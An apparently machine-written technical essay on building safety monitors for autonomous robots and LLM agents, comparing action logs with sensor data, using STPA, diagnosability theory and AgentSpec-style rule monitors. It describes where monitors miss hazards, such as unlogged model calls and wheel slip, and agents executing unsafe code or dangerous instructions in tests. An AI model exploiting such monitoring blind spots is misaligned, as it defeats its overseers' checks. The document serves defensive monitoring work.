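# Monitoring Autonomous Systems from Software Action Logs and from Sensor and Physical-State Data

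## What a monitor can see

A safety monitor for an autonomous system is a separate process that reads data from the system while it runs and raises an alarm or intervenes when something goes wrong. Some monitors read only the action log, a time-stamped record of the software's commands, tool calls, messages and approvals, and the replies it received. For a program that edits files or books flights, the log covers most of what matters, because the program acts inside computers that keep records. A robot, a vehicle or a chemical plant also has a physical state, which is its position, motion, forces and surroundings, whether or not anything measures them. A monitor can observe this state only through sensor data, such as camera images, laser distance measurements, wheel speeds and motor currents.

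*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a mobile warehouse robot that is told to "move to the target pallet" and drives down an aisle at 1.2 m/s. Suppose such a robot has to travel 12 metres to pallet 7 but is standing on spilled oil, and its sensors take ten readings a second. The software issues the command, the motor controller accepts it, and the wheels reach the commanded speed, but the robot does not move. The table shows the action log beside a selection of invented readings from two sensors.

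| Time | Action log | Wheel speed | Laser distance to end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | drive to pallet 7, 1.2 m/s, accepted | 0.00 m/s | 20.01 m |
| 1.0 s | no entry | 1.19 m/s | 20.00 m |
| 1.1 s | no entry | 1.21 m/s | 19.99 m |
| 1.2 s | no entry | 1.20 m/s | 20.01 m |
| 11.0 s | drive to pallet 7, succeeded | 0.00 m/s | 20.00 m |

The last log entry records an arrival because the robot's software works out its position by adding up wheel rotations. After one second of speeding up, nine at full speed and one of slowing down, the total reaches 12 metres. Many real robots also correct their position against a laser map, which makes this mistake less likely, but this example uses a simpler robot because it is easier to reason about.

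### The control loop

The robot works in a loop. Its sensors take readings, and the software uses them to produce a state estimate, which is an estimate of the robot's position and speed. The software then uses the estimate to choose the next movement and sends a command to the motors. The robot moves, or fails to, and the sensors take new readings. Engineers call this a closed loop because each command depends on the latest measurements. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a set of slides on a hazard analysis method, describes the same loop, in which a controller acts on a physical process, receives feedback, forms beliefs from it and makes decisions based on those beliefs.

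Nav2's *Controller Server*, a documentation page for an open-source robot navigation package, lists a default control loop rate of 20 cycles per second. The loop gets the robot's measured speed from odometry, the robot's running record of its own motion. At that rate, the single line "drive to pallet 7" represents about 220 speed commands, which a log may or may not keep.

Nothing in the loop guarantees that a command takes effect. Leveson and Thomas (2018) warn in the *STPA Handbook* that a diagram of who controls what "does not assume obedience". A command may never reach the motor or brake. The motor may receive it but respond weakly or not at all, or the motor may work correctly while the machine as a whole does not respond. In their example of this last case, the controller sends a brake command to an aircraft on a wet runway and the brakes come on, but the wheels hydroplane and the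 aircraft does not slow down. The robot on the oil has the same problem. Its wrong position then feeds into the next round of the loop, so every later command may be right for a robot 12 metres further along than this one.

### Five kinds of evidence

A monitor could use five kinds of evidence about those eleven seconds. From closest to the software's decision to furthest from it, they are the command issued, the acknowledgement returned, the state estimate, the sensor data, and a measurement from a device the system does not control.

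The logged command proves that the software requested a specific movement at a specific time, with specific arguments, which is enough to determine whether it requested something forbidden. The command doesn't prove that the request went anywhere, and the strength of the evidence for that depends on which component wrote the entry. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of the records produced by agents built on language models. Most of the logging methods it compares sit inside the agent's own software, while a smaller group intercepts traffic where the software hands over to a tool, a network or the operating system. An entry made at this boundary is better evidence that the command left the software, but it usually carries less context, so someone has to work out which task the command belonged to.

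An acknowledgement comes from whatever received the command. In ROS 2, a common software platform for robots, long-running jobs such as navigation follow a fixed protocol. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) describes its parts: a goal request, an acceptance or rejection, progress feedback, status updates, a final result and possibly a cancellation, all linked by one identifier. "Accepted" proves that the receiving program took on the goal, while "succeeded" proves only that the program's own test for success was met. Nav2's example settings allow an error of 0.25 m, and the test compares the goal with the position that the software supplies, so the slipping robot passes.

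Operators made the same mistake, with far more at stake, during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open while control room instruments, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), indicated that it was closed. The operators relied on a lamp that showed whether the valve's solenoid had power, which reflected the order to the valve. No instrument showed the valve's position directly. Cooling water poured out without the staff realising it.

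The state estimate is at least about the world. It proves what information the software was using when it made a decision, so it is the best evidence for why a command came out as it did, but it may still be false. A false estimate can pass every check, as Or describes. An out-of-date map makes the aisle look clear, and the planner proposes a shortcut. A filter for harmful instructions finds nothing wrong with fetching a pallet, and the low-level controller accepts the speed command because it treats the map as valid. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, observe that traditional safety monitors check the system's decisions and often assume the state estimate is correct. Action logs also contain estimates. This robot calculates a progress message such as "3.4 m to go" from wheel rotations, not from observing the aisle, so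 a monitor should give it no more weight than any other estimate based on wheel rotations.

Sensor data prove that a given device produced a given reading at a given time. A wheel speed of 1.2 m/s is good evidence that the wheels are turning and leaves open whether the robot is moving. Leveson and Thomas describe the reverse case on a landing aircraft, where wheel speed can drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid system works. A brake controller that reads zero as "stopped" will then fail to brake. The sensor is healthy and the reading correct, yet it misleads. For the anti-skid function itself, which has to recognise a skid, the handbook lists two sources of feedback: wheel speeds and an inertial reference unit, which senses the aircraft's own motion. On the robot, the laser distance can serve as the second source, because it stays at 20 metres while the wheels turn. (Sensors can also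 be faulty, and then two readings that disagree do not settle which one is wrong.)

The data source furthest from the robot's decision is a device outside the system's control, such as a ceiling camera that belongs to the warehouse and runs on its own computer. It records where the robot was, to within the camera's accuracy, and no fault in the robot's software or sensors can alter the picture. It shows nothing outside its view, and somebody has to align its clock and coordinates with the robot's before comparing the two. It also carries no information about intent, so a robot spinning its wheels on oil looks much like one parked for the night. Standing still is a failure only if the robot was commanded to move, so a monitor with good physical data still needs the log to check for that command.

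### Events and samples

The log and the sensor data differ in form as well as in origin. A log is a list of discrete events, each with a name and arguments, so rules about it can be exact. Paltrinieri and Ferrando built a monitor for a simulated robot with an arm that rejects any request to open the gripper while a navigation goal is active. A goal is active from the time the navigation software accepts it until the software reports that it has ended, so the rule either holds or fails at every log entry. Another of their rules allows navigation only when the arm is folded or in a carrying posture. To check that rule, the monitor needs the joint angles as well as the list of events.

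Physical quantities change continuously, but sensors sample them at intervals. At ten readings a second, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s covers 12 cm between readings, and nothing records what happens in that gap. The readings are also noisy. In the table, 1.19, 1.21 and 1.20 all mean "driving at 1.2 m/s", so a log-style rule such as "speed equals 1.2" would fail on most samples of a normal trip. The rule needs a tolerance, and usually a minimum time that the speed must stay outside it before the rule fails.

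Noise gets worse when the monitor calculates a quantity from others. Suppose each laser distance has a random error of about 1 cm. The speed over an interval Δt is the difference between two distances divided by Δt, so its typical error is √2 × 1 cm / Δt. This is 14 cm/s for neighbouring readings, which are 0.1 s apart. Using readings 1 s apart reduces the error to 1.4 cm/s, but the monitor then needs up to a second to register a change in speed fully.

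An action log can normally go ten seconds without a new entry during a drive, but if no new laser reading arrives for that long, the sensor or its connection has failed. If the software keeps passing on the last value, the data will look steady despite the failure. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists such stale observations, along with calibration drift, among the problems that lightweight monitors check for.

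Methods for physical data do not transfer to logs either. Averaging neighbouring samples makes sense for wheel speeds, but the average of "open gripper" and "close gripper" is meaningless. Turning measurements into events such as "robot stopped" always requires a cut-off that somebody chose. Nav2, for example, sets any measured forward speed below 0.0001 m/s to zero by default before the steering software receives it, and its example configuration uses a cut-off ten times higher.

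### Hazards, and the moment to act

The monitor looks for a hazard, a condition of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Leveson and Thomas insist on separating hazards from their causes. For the warehouse robot, the hazard is being closer to a person or an object than the distance it needs to stop, even on a night when nobody steps into the aisle. Wheel slip is one possible cause, since a robot whose position estimate is off by 12 metres may later turn into a rack where its software places a junction.

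Ferreira and colleagues give the usual way of making such a hazard checkable: compare the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser detects. Or supplies the arithmetic. The stopping distance is

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m,

where v is the speed, τ the delay between perceiving and reacting, a the deceleration under braking and m a safety margin. With v = 1.2 m/s, τ = 0.25 s, a = 1.6 m/s² and m = 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.95 m. The value of a depends on the floor. If a slippery patch halves it, the same robot needs 1.4 m, and no log entry will have changed.

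A monitor can act on this at three moments. The first is before an action starts, when the monitor can block it. If a hidden stretch of aisle leaves only 0.8 m reliably clear, Or's rule blocks the command. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor sits between the program that requests an action and the program that carries it out. When it blocks a forbidden request, it sends a rejection so that the requesting program does not wait forever. In their benchmark with one such pair of programs, the checking added roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds per action. However, blocking can use only evidence that exists before the movement, and for the robot on the oil there is no reason to refuse the command until its wheels turn.

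A monitor that raises alarms during an action catches problems that develop after the action starts. By then it can no longer reject the command and has to request a cancellation. Paltrinieri and Ferrando point out that suppressing the progress messages does not help, because the robot carries on and the observer can no longer follow its progress. A cancellation is also a command, so its log entry does not prove that the machine has stopped. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, distinguishes monitors that use only past measurements from those that also forecast the system's behaviour. If the forecasting model is good, a forecast can allow the monitor to raise the alarm before the rule is broken.

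An investigator reconstructing a failure afterwards has no deadline and can use the whole record, including data from after the failure. But the record contains only what someone chose to store. An investigator with only the slipping robot's action log would find "accepted" and, eleven seconds later, "succeeded", with no sign of the slip.

### Measuring a monitor

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the monitor flags. If the robot slips 20 times in a month and the monitor flags 17 of them, its sensitivity is 85%. Measuring sensitivity requires evidence other than the monitor's alarms, because the alarms leave out the 3 slips it missed.

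The false alarm rate is how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing is wrong, per run or per hour. In a robotics forum question, *Configuring the progress checker in Navigation2*, ninamwa (2020) reported that navigation failed whenever the speed was set low, because the controller "fails to make progress". The software still works the same way. Nav2's *PoseProgressChecker* has default settings of 0.5 m and 10 seconds, so a healthy robot that drives straight ahead at less than 5 cm/s will trip it. The unit matters when comparing false alarm rates. A check that errs once in 10,000 times will produce three or four false alarms an hour if it runs ten times a second, which is 36,000 times an hour.

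Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure to the first alarm. Suppose the robot is driving normally at 1.2 m/s when it hits the oil and stops with its wheels spinning. Until then, the progress check's clock had restarted about every 0.4 seconds, each time the robot covered another half metre, so the alarm comes nearly ten seconds after the slip begins. A shorter time allowance would reduce the delay but raise more alarms for robots that are only moving slowly. This assumes the check receives the robot's true position. According to ROS's *Class SimpleProgressChecker*, the check uses the "current pose" that other software passes to it. If that pose is calculated from wheel rotations alone, the check registers steady progress all the way to pallet 7 and never raises an alarm, whatever distance and time are set.

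## Finding which hazards show in an action log

An engineer can work out on paper, before building a monitor, that a progress check based on wheel rotations will miss the oil. The engineer lists the commands the robot can give, writes down the circumstances in which each would be dangerous, and marks which of those circumstances the log records. For each danger, the engineer tries to describe a harmless run that would leave the same log. If such a run exists, the monitor needs data beyond the log to detect that danger.

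### Unsafe control actions

The first half of the procedure comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method of Leveson and Thomas. Their *STPA Handbook* defines an unsafe control action as a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and in the worst-case environment. The context is essential because engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. Thomas's *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2023) gives the example of a car's computer that shifts into park while the car is moving. The same command is routine in a parking space, and the two log entries would look alike.

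A complete entry on the list has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. For the warehouse robot, one entry might read: the navigation software / gives / a command to drive at 1.2 m/s / while a pallet blocks the aisle / so the robot comes closer to an object than its stopping distance. An action log can supply the first three parts, but the engineer has to check where the context would come from.

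A controller can make four types of error. First, it may fail to give a command that the situation requires. Second, it may give a command that is dangerous in that situation, including one for too much, too little or the wrong direction. Third, it may give a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order. The fourth type, a command that stops too soon or lasts too long, applies only to commands with a duration, such as holding a brake. If the robot has separate commands to start and stop braking, releasing the brake early is an error of the third type. Leveson and Thomas claim that the four types cover every case, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies them to advanced AI models.

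Here are all four for the robot, each in two versions.

| Type of error | Context that the log can record | Context that needs physical data |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No stop command after an operator's logged request to halt | No stop command while a person stands 0.5 m ahead |
| Given | A 1.2 m/s command after a supervisor has limited the fleet to 0.5 m/s | A 1.2 m/s command while a pallet blocks the aisle |
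| Wrong time or order | A command to open the gripper before the navigation goal has ended | A command to resume driving before a person has left the aisle |
| Wrong duration | A drive command that continues after the permit for the trip has expired | A brake command that ends while the robot is still rolling |

Every type appears in both columns, so knowing the type doesn't tell the engineer whether a log is enough.

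In practice, the list for a robot leans heavily towards the right-hand column. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, presents an analysis from Amazon Robotics of a warehouse robot that works among people. It lists nine unsafe control actions, and the context of every one includes some fact about the warehouse. In one, the robot resumes driving with a person 0.8 m away because its perception software has regained confidence. In another, the robot slows down near a person, but only to 1.5 m/s where the limit is 1.0. A log would contain the resume command and the figure of 1.5 m/s, but neither breaks a rule unless the monitor knows where the person is. (The analysis belongs to a proposed design that Amazon had not yet tried in a pilot.)

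In a digital system, a good log can contain everything a monitor needs to detect some hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI software that helps people carry out safety analyses. One of the hazards is that the software emails a report while validation errors are unresolved. A log can record both the email and the errors because both exist inside the software. Another hazard is an unlogged call to the AI model, which a monitor that reads only the log will miss.

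Using the list also helps analysts avoid judging commands by their wording. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built safety monitors for language models that steer simulated cars. They define failure by outcomes, such as a collision, because the words "steer left" are neither safe nor unsafe in themselves. They also point out that refusing to act can be dangerous. If a car is approaching an obstacle at speed, a monitor that blocks the steering command may cause a crash. In STPA terms, the blocked command counts as one that was not given.

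### The identical-log test

If the robot makes the same trip twice, once on a dry floor and once on oil, and leaves the same log both times, a monitor that reads only the log gets the same input for both trips. A deterministic monitor therefore raises an alarm on both trips or on neither, and one that includes some randomness raises an alarm with the same probability on each. Using a larger model or a more elaborate rule doesn't change this.

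Specialists in discrete-event systems (systems modelled as a series of distinct steps) have studied this problem, called diagnosability, since a 1995 paper by Sampath and others. A fault is diagnosable if an observer can always detect it within some fixed number of steps. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) proves that a fault is not diagnosable within D steps exactly when there are two possible runs, one with the fault and one without, whose visible records match until D steps after the fault. A monitor can therefore catch every fault within D steps without ever raising a false alarm if and only if no such pair exists.

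Two logs match only if their timing and gaps match too. Bollig works through four small systems, each with a fault that the observer can't see directly, and all four have counterparts on the robot:

- The fault always produces a distinctive entry two steps later. This would be the case if every blocked aisle led to a "retry" entry after a fixed time, and the monitor could then guarantee a delay of two steps.
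- The fault leaves the record unchanged, as the oil does. No monitor of that record can detect it.
- The fault leaves a gap where a healthy system always makes an entry. If the robot's software logs a routine "still running" message every second, a monitor that counts seconds can notice the first missing message.
- The fault produces a distinctive entry eventually, but with no limit on how long that takes. A planner might wait any length of time before it retries, so the monitor will find out one day but cannot guarantee when. At 1.2 m/s the robot covers its stopping distance of 0.95 m in 0.8 seconds, so a warning without a deadline is of little use for avoiding a collision.

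For a system with a finite number of states, a computer can search for matching pairs. Bollig states that the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the model, but the answer is reliable only if the model is accurate, and the model has to include the oil. *A remark on diagnosability verification* (2026) adds that a common version of the check also assumes that the system never halts permanently and never runs forever without producing a visible event. A robot whose computer crashes violates the first assumption. Engineers sometimes patch the model by adding an invisible step that repeats forever after the halt, but the paper gives an example where this changes the answer.

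Sometimes a small software change can make a hazard visible in a log that would otherwise look normal. In one of Negri's scenarios, radio interference blocks an emergency stop message. The robot's protocol has no acknowledgements, so the sender's log looks the same whether or not the message arrives. Negri proposes that the receiver acknowledge safety commands within 10 milliseconds and that the sender repeat an unacknowledged command up to three times. A lost stop command then shows in the log as a missing acknowledgement, which the monitor can detect without a new sensor.

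Adding a sensor can also fail to distinguish a faulty system from a working one if the system never uses the faulty part in a way that exposes the fault. *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1996) models a small heating system with a pump, a valve, a pressure sensor and a flow sensor. The controller repeatedly opens the valve, starts the pump, stops the pump and closes the valve. If the valve sticks open, all the readings stay normal. The valve is supposed to be open while the pump runs, so water flows as expected. The pump is already off when the controller tells the valve to close, so no water flows whether or not the valve closes.

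The sensor readings that Sampath and colleagues list for each state suggest that finding this fault depends as much on the order of the commands as on the choice of sensors. With the pump running, there is flow through a stuck-open valve but not through a closed one. A controller that closed the valve just before stopping the pump would therefore expose the fault on every cycle, provided the pump can tolerate running briefly against a closed valve.

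A monitor that blocks commands has to predict a fault, which is harder than recognising it afterwards. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) describes a procedure for determining which is possible. The procedure first checks whether an observer can predict the fault k observations ahead, and reduces k if not. If prediction fails even at k = 0, it checks whether the observer can diagnose the fault afterwards.

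Even a complete log doesn't let a monitor enforce every rule exactly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a monitor can block every forbidden sequence of actions, and no permitted one, only if some program can always decide whether a given sequence is forbidden. The gripper rule meets this condition, but a rule against running any program that would eventually delete the robot's map does not, because no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. When a rule fails the condition, a monitor that blocks every forbidden sequence must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

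### What commands reveal about the world

Some physical hazards show up in the action log because the robot reacts to its surroundings. If a pallet falls across the aisle, for example, the laser detects it, the software updates its map, and the planner finds no way through. The log then records a cancelled goal, a second attempt and perhaps a new route. If the log keeps every speed command, it may also show the commanded speed dropping from 1.2 to 0.7 to 0.3 m/s. A monitor without access to the laser can infer from these entries that something is probably in the way.

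A fixed command sequence offers no such clues. A robot programmed to drive forward for eleven seconds, lower its forks and reverse issues the same commands whether the aisle is clear or blocked. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, call this open-loop control, because the commands do not depend on the state of what they control. A log of open-loop commands may still contain a little indirect information, for example if a dispatcher cancels trips on days when the floor is wet.

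*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) expresses the difference between open-loop and closed-loop control as a quantity, mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Control is open-loop if the mutual information between the command and the current state is zero, and closed-loop if it is above zero. Touchette and Lloyd's earlier paper from 2000, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, connects this to how well a controller can perform:

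ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH is how much control reduces uncertainty about the system's state, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between that state, X, and the controller, C. So the advantage of closed-loop control over the best open-loop control cannot exceed the information the controller has gathered. If a robot copes with fallen pallets better than any fixed program could, it must have taken in information about them, and some of that information may reach the log through the robot's commands.

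But information about the aisle must pass through the sensor, the state estimate and the command before it reaches the log. Each step can lose some of it, and no step can restore what an earlier one lost. On the oil, the loss happens at the first step, because the loop responds to the wheels' movement and not to the robot's movement through the aisle.

The log is therefore biased toward hazards that the robot has already detected and is trying to handle. In one of Negri's scenarios, a passing robot blocks the laser's view for 67 milliseconds and a person steps into the blind spot. The robot doesn't issue a stop command because its software hasn't detected the person. The log of that moment looks like a log of an empty aisle, even though a second check would be most useful then.

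### The blocked aisle in numbers

Many hazards change the log only sometimes. In a hypothetical example, the robot makes 1,000 runs and meets a blocked aisle in 20 of them. The software logs a retry in 40% of the blocked runs. In the others, the robot waits or takes another route, and the software doesn't log the reason. The software also logs a retry in 1% of clear runs, for example after a brief network fault.

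A monitor that raises an alarm at every retry flags 8 of the 20 blocked runs and 1% of the 980 clear runs, which is 9.8 false alarms on average. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 8 / 17.8, or 45%. More than half the alarms are false despite the low false alarm rate because clear runs outnumber blocked ones by 49 to 1.

A sensor that measures the clearance ahead might report a blockage in 95% of blocked runs and 0.5% of clear ones. With this sensor, the monitor would catch 19 blocked runs and raise 4.9 false alarms, for a precision of 79%. Missed blockages would fall from 12 to 1.

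Could a better algorithm get more out of the log? The answer depends on how much the logs of blocked runs differ from those of clear runs. Statisticians measure this with the total variation distance. To find it, consider every possible set of logs and calculate how much more often blocked runs fall into the set than clear runs do. The largest difference is the distance, which is 0 if the two kinds of run produce the same logs equally often and 1 if they never produce the same log. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper about models that rank stocks, gives the limit in a form that applies to any detector. If TV is the total variation distance, then

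miss rate + false alarm rate ≥ 1 − TV.

A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of blocked runs and the share of clear runs that it classifies correctly. The highest it can reach is (1 + TV) / 2. If retries are the only difference between the logs, TV is 0.40 − 0.01 = 0.39, so the two error rates must add up to at least 61%. The simple retry alarm reaches this minimum, with error rates of 60% and 1%. A more elaborate model could trade one kind of error for the other but could not reduce the total. For the clearance sensor, TV is 0.945, so the minimum total is 5.5%. When the logs are identical, TV is 0 and the best balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

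The same comparison can be made in bits. Before a run, the uncertainty about whether the aisle will be blocked is only 0.14 bits, because the aisle is almost never blocked. Knowing whether the log contains a retry reduces this uncertainty by about 0.03 bits, while knowing the clearance sensor's reading reduces it by about 0.11 bits.

Repetition can make up for a weak signal. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if two sources of text differ at all, a detector can tell them apart with enough independent samples. The same is true of logs. Suppose the pallet stays in the aisle for ten trips and each trip has the same independent chance of a retry. A monitor that raises an alarm after at least two retries in ten trips would catch 95% of such blockages, with a false alarm in 0.4% of ten-trip periods when the aisle is clear. This is about as good as a single reading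 from the clearance sensor, but by then the robot has approached the pallet ten times. More trips wouldn't help detect the oil, because it doesn't change the robot's logs at all.

### When more data make a monitor worse

An extra signal can make a real monitor worse. This can't happen to an ideal detector, which is designed with exact knowledge of how informative the signal is and can ignore it if it is useless. Suppose an engineer has both the retries and the clearance sensor and raises an alarm when either one fires. If the two signals err independently, this monitor catches 19.4 blocked runs instead of 19, but false alarms triple from 4.9 to 14.7 and precision drops from 79% to 57%.

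The probability that the aisle is blocked is 99% when the sensor reports a blockage and the action log contains a retry, 70% when only the sensor reports a blockage, and 4% when there is only a retry. Unless missing a blockage is many times worse than a false alarm, the ideal detector would use retries to confirm a blockage the sensor reports and ignore them when the sensor reports a clear aisle.

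A trained monitor has to learn these probabilities from examples, and dangerous examples are rare. Suppose a trial has only three blocked runs and records 100 additional signals unrelated to the aisle, each of which is on in half of all runs. Each signal has a one in eight chance of being on in all three blocked runs, so about a dozen will appear to detect every blockage. Training may give weight to some of them, which would make the monitor perform worse in the warehouse.

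A model may also use the right data poorly. Pandya and colleagues gave several language models, without any special training, a text description of the simulated car's position and heading and its distances to obstacles and road edges, and asked them to keep the car safe. With GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, 59% of trips ended in failure. A much smaller model, trained on the outcomes of simulated trips, received the same kind of description and failed in 19%. Even this model overestimated its ability to recover, and flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery attempt then failed. A reference monitor with direct access to the simulator's state failed in 13% of trips. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but most of the gap in this experiment came from training rather than the information available.

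The engineer can now list the minimum evidence needed to distinguish a harmful run from a safe one for each hazard on the list. The table applies only if the sensors work, because some sensor faults look normal in both the action log and the sensor data.

| Hazard | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Command with a forbidden value | The logged command |
| Commands in a forbidden order | The logged commands, with the start and end of each goal |
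| Stop command lost in transmission | An acknowledgement from the receiver |
| Software that has frozen | Regular "still running" entries and a clock |
| Blocked aisle | Retries in the log for a weak warning, a clearance sensor for a reliable one |
| Person within the stopping distance | A sensor that detects people, and the robot's actual speed |
| Wheels turning while the robot stands still | The drive command, and a measurement of motion that doesn't depend on the wheels |
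| Out-of-date map | The map, and a current measurement of the same place |
| Valve stuck open | A command to close it while the pump is running, and a flow sensor |

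## Building a monitor on action logs, and what it catches

A monitor that reads only the action log works best when the danger is in the commands or in something missing between them. This invented warehouse log contains three such problems.

| Time | Issued by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | supervisor | fleet speed limit set to 0.5 m/s |
| 09:02:10 | dispatcher | trip 41 to pallet 7 approved |
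| 09:02:11 | navigation software | trip 41: drive to pallet 7 at 1.2 m/s |
| 09:02:14 | arm software | trip 41: open gripper |
| 09:02:20 | navigation software | trip 42: drive to pallet 9 at 0.5 m/s |

The first drive command exceeds the speed limit, the gripper command comes before the drive has ended, and nobody approved trip 42. The monitor can also identify who issued each command. It can detect unusual volume by counting entries, such as 60 drive commands in a minute from a program that normally sends two.

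Each of these checks works only if the log includes the field it needs. Without trip numbers, a monitor could mistake the approval for trip 41 for an approval of trip 42. Names alone also don't show whether a command was authorised. In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues count a logging method as recording permissions only if it keeps the information that determines whether an action is allowed, such as the access an agent has been granted.

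### Rules over events and their order

The most direct design is a list of rules that a program checks at each new event. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for writing such rules for agents built on language models. A rule names a trigger, one or more conditions to check, and a response to enforce. In their first example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. The warehouse speed limit could look like this in the same form:

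```
rule @fleet_speed_limit
trigger drive
check speed_above_fleet_limit
enforce stop
end
```

The engineer writes the condition as a short function that returns true or false. Here the function would find the latest speed limit in the log and compare that limit with the speed in the new command. If a rule has several conditions, the monitor responds only when all of them are true. It can stop the task, prompt the user, run a substitute action, or send the violation to the language model so that it can plan again.

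AgentSpec connects to the agent's software before each action, after each result and at the end of the task. The same rule format works for very different machines, but the rules' conditions need different information for each.

| | Code agent | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Run a Python program | Pour | Any change in the car's state |
| Condition | The program requests data from an unapproved website and outputs it | The target is not on a list of things that may get wet | The vehicle ahead is closer than 10 m |
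| Response | Ask the user | Stop | Set minimum distances for following, yielding and overtaking |
| Where the facts come from | The text of the program | The identity of the object below the mug | An estimate of the distance ahead |

The code agent's request contains everything its rule needs. The household robot's "pour" command is the same whether the target is a houseplant or a laptop. The benchmark's planned steps name the object, so the rule can look it up, but a robot in a real kitchen has to recognise the object with its camera. The driving rule needs the distance to the next car, which isn't in any command. If the car's perception software misses the vehicle ahead, the rule's condition stays false and the rule doesn't trigger. The household and driving rules therefore depend on physical state, and a later section covers how to write rules over measured quantities.

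For the code agent, the paper reports that AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of unsafe executions. The tests covered 25 types of risk with 30 instructions each, and the agent tried to run a program in 422 of the 750 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The share rises to 91% if we exclude two categories in which the agent's programs lacked the flaw the instruction asked for. Most of the remaining misses were side-channel vulnerabilities, where a program leaks information indirectly. The rules flagged 3 of the 25 programs in that category. Human inspection found 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless.

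With the rules, the household robot carried out none of the dangerous instructions, compared with up to 79% in a category without them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The car obeyed the traffic rules in every run of eight driving scenarios. These are good results for known dangers, but the researchers wrote the code and household rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmarks, and took the driving rules from an earlier project on the same scenarios.

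Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write rules. These caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, the paper reports 96% precision and 71% sensitivity (which it calls recall). Elsewhere it gives the 96% as the share of dangerous tasks blocked, which contradicts the 71%. One generated rule banned all pouring, even onto houseplants. Another applied a bad-weather speed limit only in the fast lane. Newer models may write better rules, but someone still has to check whether each rule covers the intended situations.

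Checking rule conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while the code and household agents took 10 to 25 seconds per task. A rule monitor is therefore fast enough to hold each action until the check finishes.

To enforce rules about the order of actions, a monitor must keep a record of earlier events. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives the example of an agent that repairs computer systems and may make changes only after an approval and a recent backup point. The monitor must also distinguish attempted actions from completed ones. Suppose the warehouse robot requests a drive without approval and the monitor blocks it. If the monitor treats this as a permanent violation, it will also reject the next request, even with a valid approval. Clearing the record after each rejection would be worse, because that would erase earlier approvals and withdrawals. Ferrando's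 solution is to check each new request against the relevant history and keep rejected attempts in a separate record for auditors.

Ferrando also proves that blocking keeps every completed action within the rules under four conditions:

- Every action passes through a point where the monitor can hold it.
- The monitor checks and releases actions one at a time.
- The monitor rejects every action that would break a rule.
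- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does stop the action.

The condition about timing is easy to overlook. Suppose only one robot may be in an aisle at a time, and two robots request entry within the same few milliseconds. If the monitor checks both requests before recording either entry, it will find the aisle free both times and let both robots in. The log will list these events in the correct order, but it will show the mistake only after both robots have been let in.

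### Statistical models of normal runs

Engineers can write rules only for problems they have thought of. A statistical monitor learns which sequences of log entries are common in healthy runs and raises an alarm when a new sequence is unusual. The simplest version counts how often one entry follows another.

Suppose that in 1,000 healthy trips, "drive accepted" is followed by "succeeded" 960 times, "retry" 30 times and "cancelled" 10 times. The monitor gives each step a score of log₂(1/p), where p is the step's probability, and adds up the scores over the trip. A success adds 0.06 bits, a retry 5.1 and a cancellation 6.6. An entry that never appeared at this point in training, such as "open gripper", would have an infinite score, so engineers assign it a small probability, such as 1 in 10,000, which adds 13.3 bits. An alarm threshold of 10 bits would catch the gripper command even if nobody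 had written a rule about grippers.

The log records the trip on the oil as "accepted, succeeded", which is the most common sequence and so gets the lowest score. The method also raises alarms for harmless new events, such as the first trip to a newly built part of the warehouse.

In *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, Katz, Hutchison and colleagues (2020) made an early measurement of this approach on robots. Their records were far more detailed than a list of commands. One tool tracked processor time and memory use, and another, Memcheck, tracked memory accesses. A third, their own SignalSeer, counted machine instructions and memory operations and recorded the highest and lowest memory addresses. An algorithm then grouped similar profiles from repeated healthy runs into clusters, each representing a normal way for the software to run.

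To score a new run, the monitor divides the run's distance from a cluster's centre by the average distance of that cluster's members from the same centre. It does this for every cluster and takes the lowest result as the score. A score above 1 raises an alarm. A run can therefore lie further from the centre of a spread-out cluster than from that of a tight one before it counts as abnormal.

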